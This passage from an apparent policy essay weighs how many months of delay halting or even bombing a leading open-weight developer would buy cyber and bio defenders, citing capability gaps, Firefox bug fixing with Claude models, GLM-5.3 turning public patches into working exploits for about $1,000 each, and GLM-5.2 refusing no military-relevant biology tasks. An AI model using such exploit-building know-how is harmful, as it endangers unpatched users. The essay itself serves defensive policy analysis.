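The wait is three months with one other developer and one month with five. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases between February 2023 and August 2026, by eight developers in China, the United States and France. Fewer developers are at the very top, and all four releases listed for 2026 came from Moonshot and Z.ai, another Chinese company.

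The developers read each other's papers and build on each other's weights, so stopping the leader could slow the others as well. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats the developers as independent. The delay could also be much longer if a dangerous ability depended on a method that only one developer knew, or on a training run that only one could afford.

An attack on all of China's compute would hit every Chinese developer at once. But an open developer needs far less compute than a country racing to superintelligence. Others could also still improve every model that Chinese companies have already published.

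American companies could still publish weights too. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it. If the United States bombed a Chinese developer while letting Amazon publish, it would risk a war to gain a delay of about three months. It could stop American releases by law, but it would then have to persuade or attack developers everywhere else.

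### What a few months are worth

Even without a strike, defenders have some time to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before an open model with the same abilities appears. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the best open model. In May, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across all abilities.

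The size of the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on one test of finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had trained it specifically to find such flaws. That score alone would suggest that defenders had no time left, but Epoch AI's broader index suggests that they had about half a year.

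If an attack removed the leading open model and bought another three months, defenders against hacking might have nine or ten months instead of six or seven. Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser shows how much a good team can do in that time. Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity flaws it had fixed in 2025. After Mozilla got early access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

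Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits this to both the new model and big improvements in how its engineers steered the models and filtered their output. Firefox is also a favorable case because one organization controls the code and can send updates to hundreds of millions of people, whereas a hospital with old equipment may wait years for a fix.

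A flaw also stays dangerous until users install the fix. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, because some people update slowly. Open models make this period riskier. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Extra months would help users catch up on old fixes, but attackers could use the same method on every new fix.

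The first months of delay are probably worth the most. Suppose defenders fix a tenth of the remaining serious flaws every month. They would fix 47% of the original flaws in the first six months and another 14% in the next three. The real rate is unknown, and new software brings new flaws, but defenders would still tend to fix the easiest flaws to find first.

The Firefox figures suggest that such delays can still matter. Even if everyone eventually gets powerful hacking tools, defenders who had them first will have fewer flaws left for attackers to exploit. Some people think it is already too late for delays to help. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) endorsed a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which Uren took to mean that these tools can no longer be kept from malicious users.

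Governments and companies can also gain time without force. Axios reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, while giving selected security partners access. Those two weeks are a sixth of the 84 days that stopping Moonshot might have gained. Closed developers can also lengthen the head start by letting defenders use a new model before they sell it, as Anthropic did with Mozilla.

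A delay of a few months would help less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because the human body can't be patched like software. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks with possible military uses that a safety group gave it. Three months might be enough for companies that sell synthetic DNA to tighten their checks on customers, but developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment usually take much longer.
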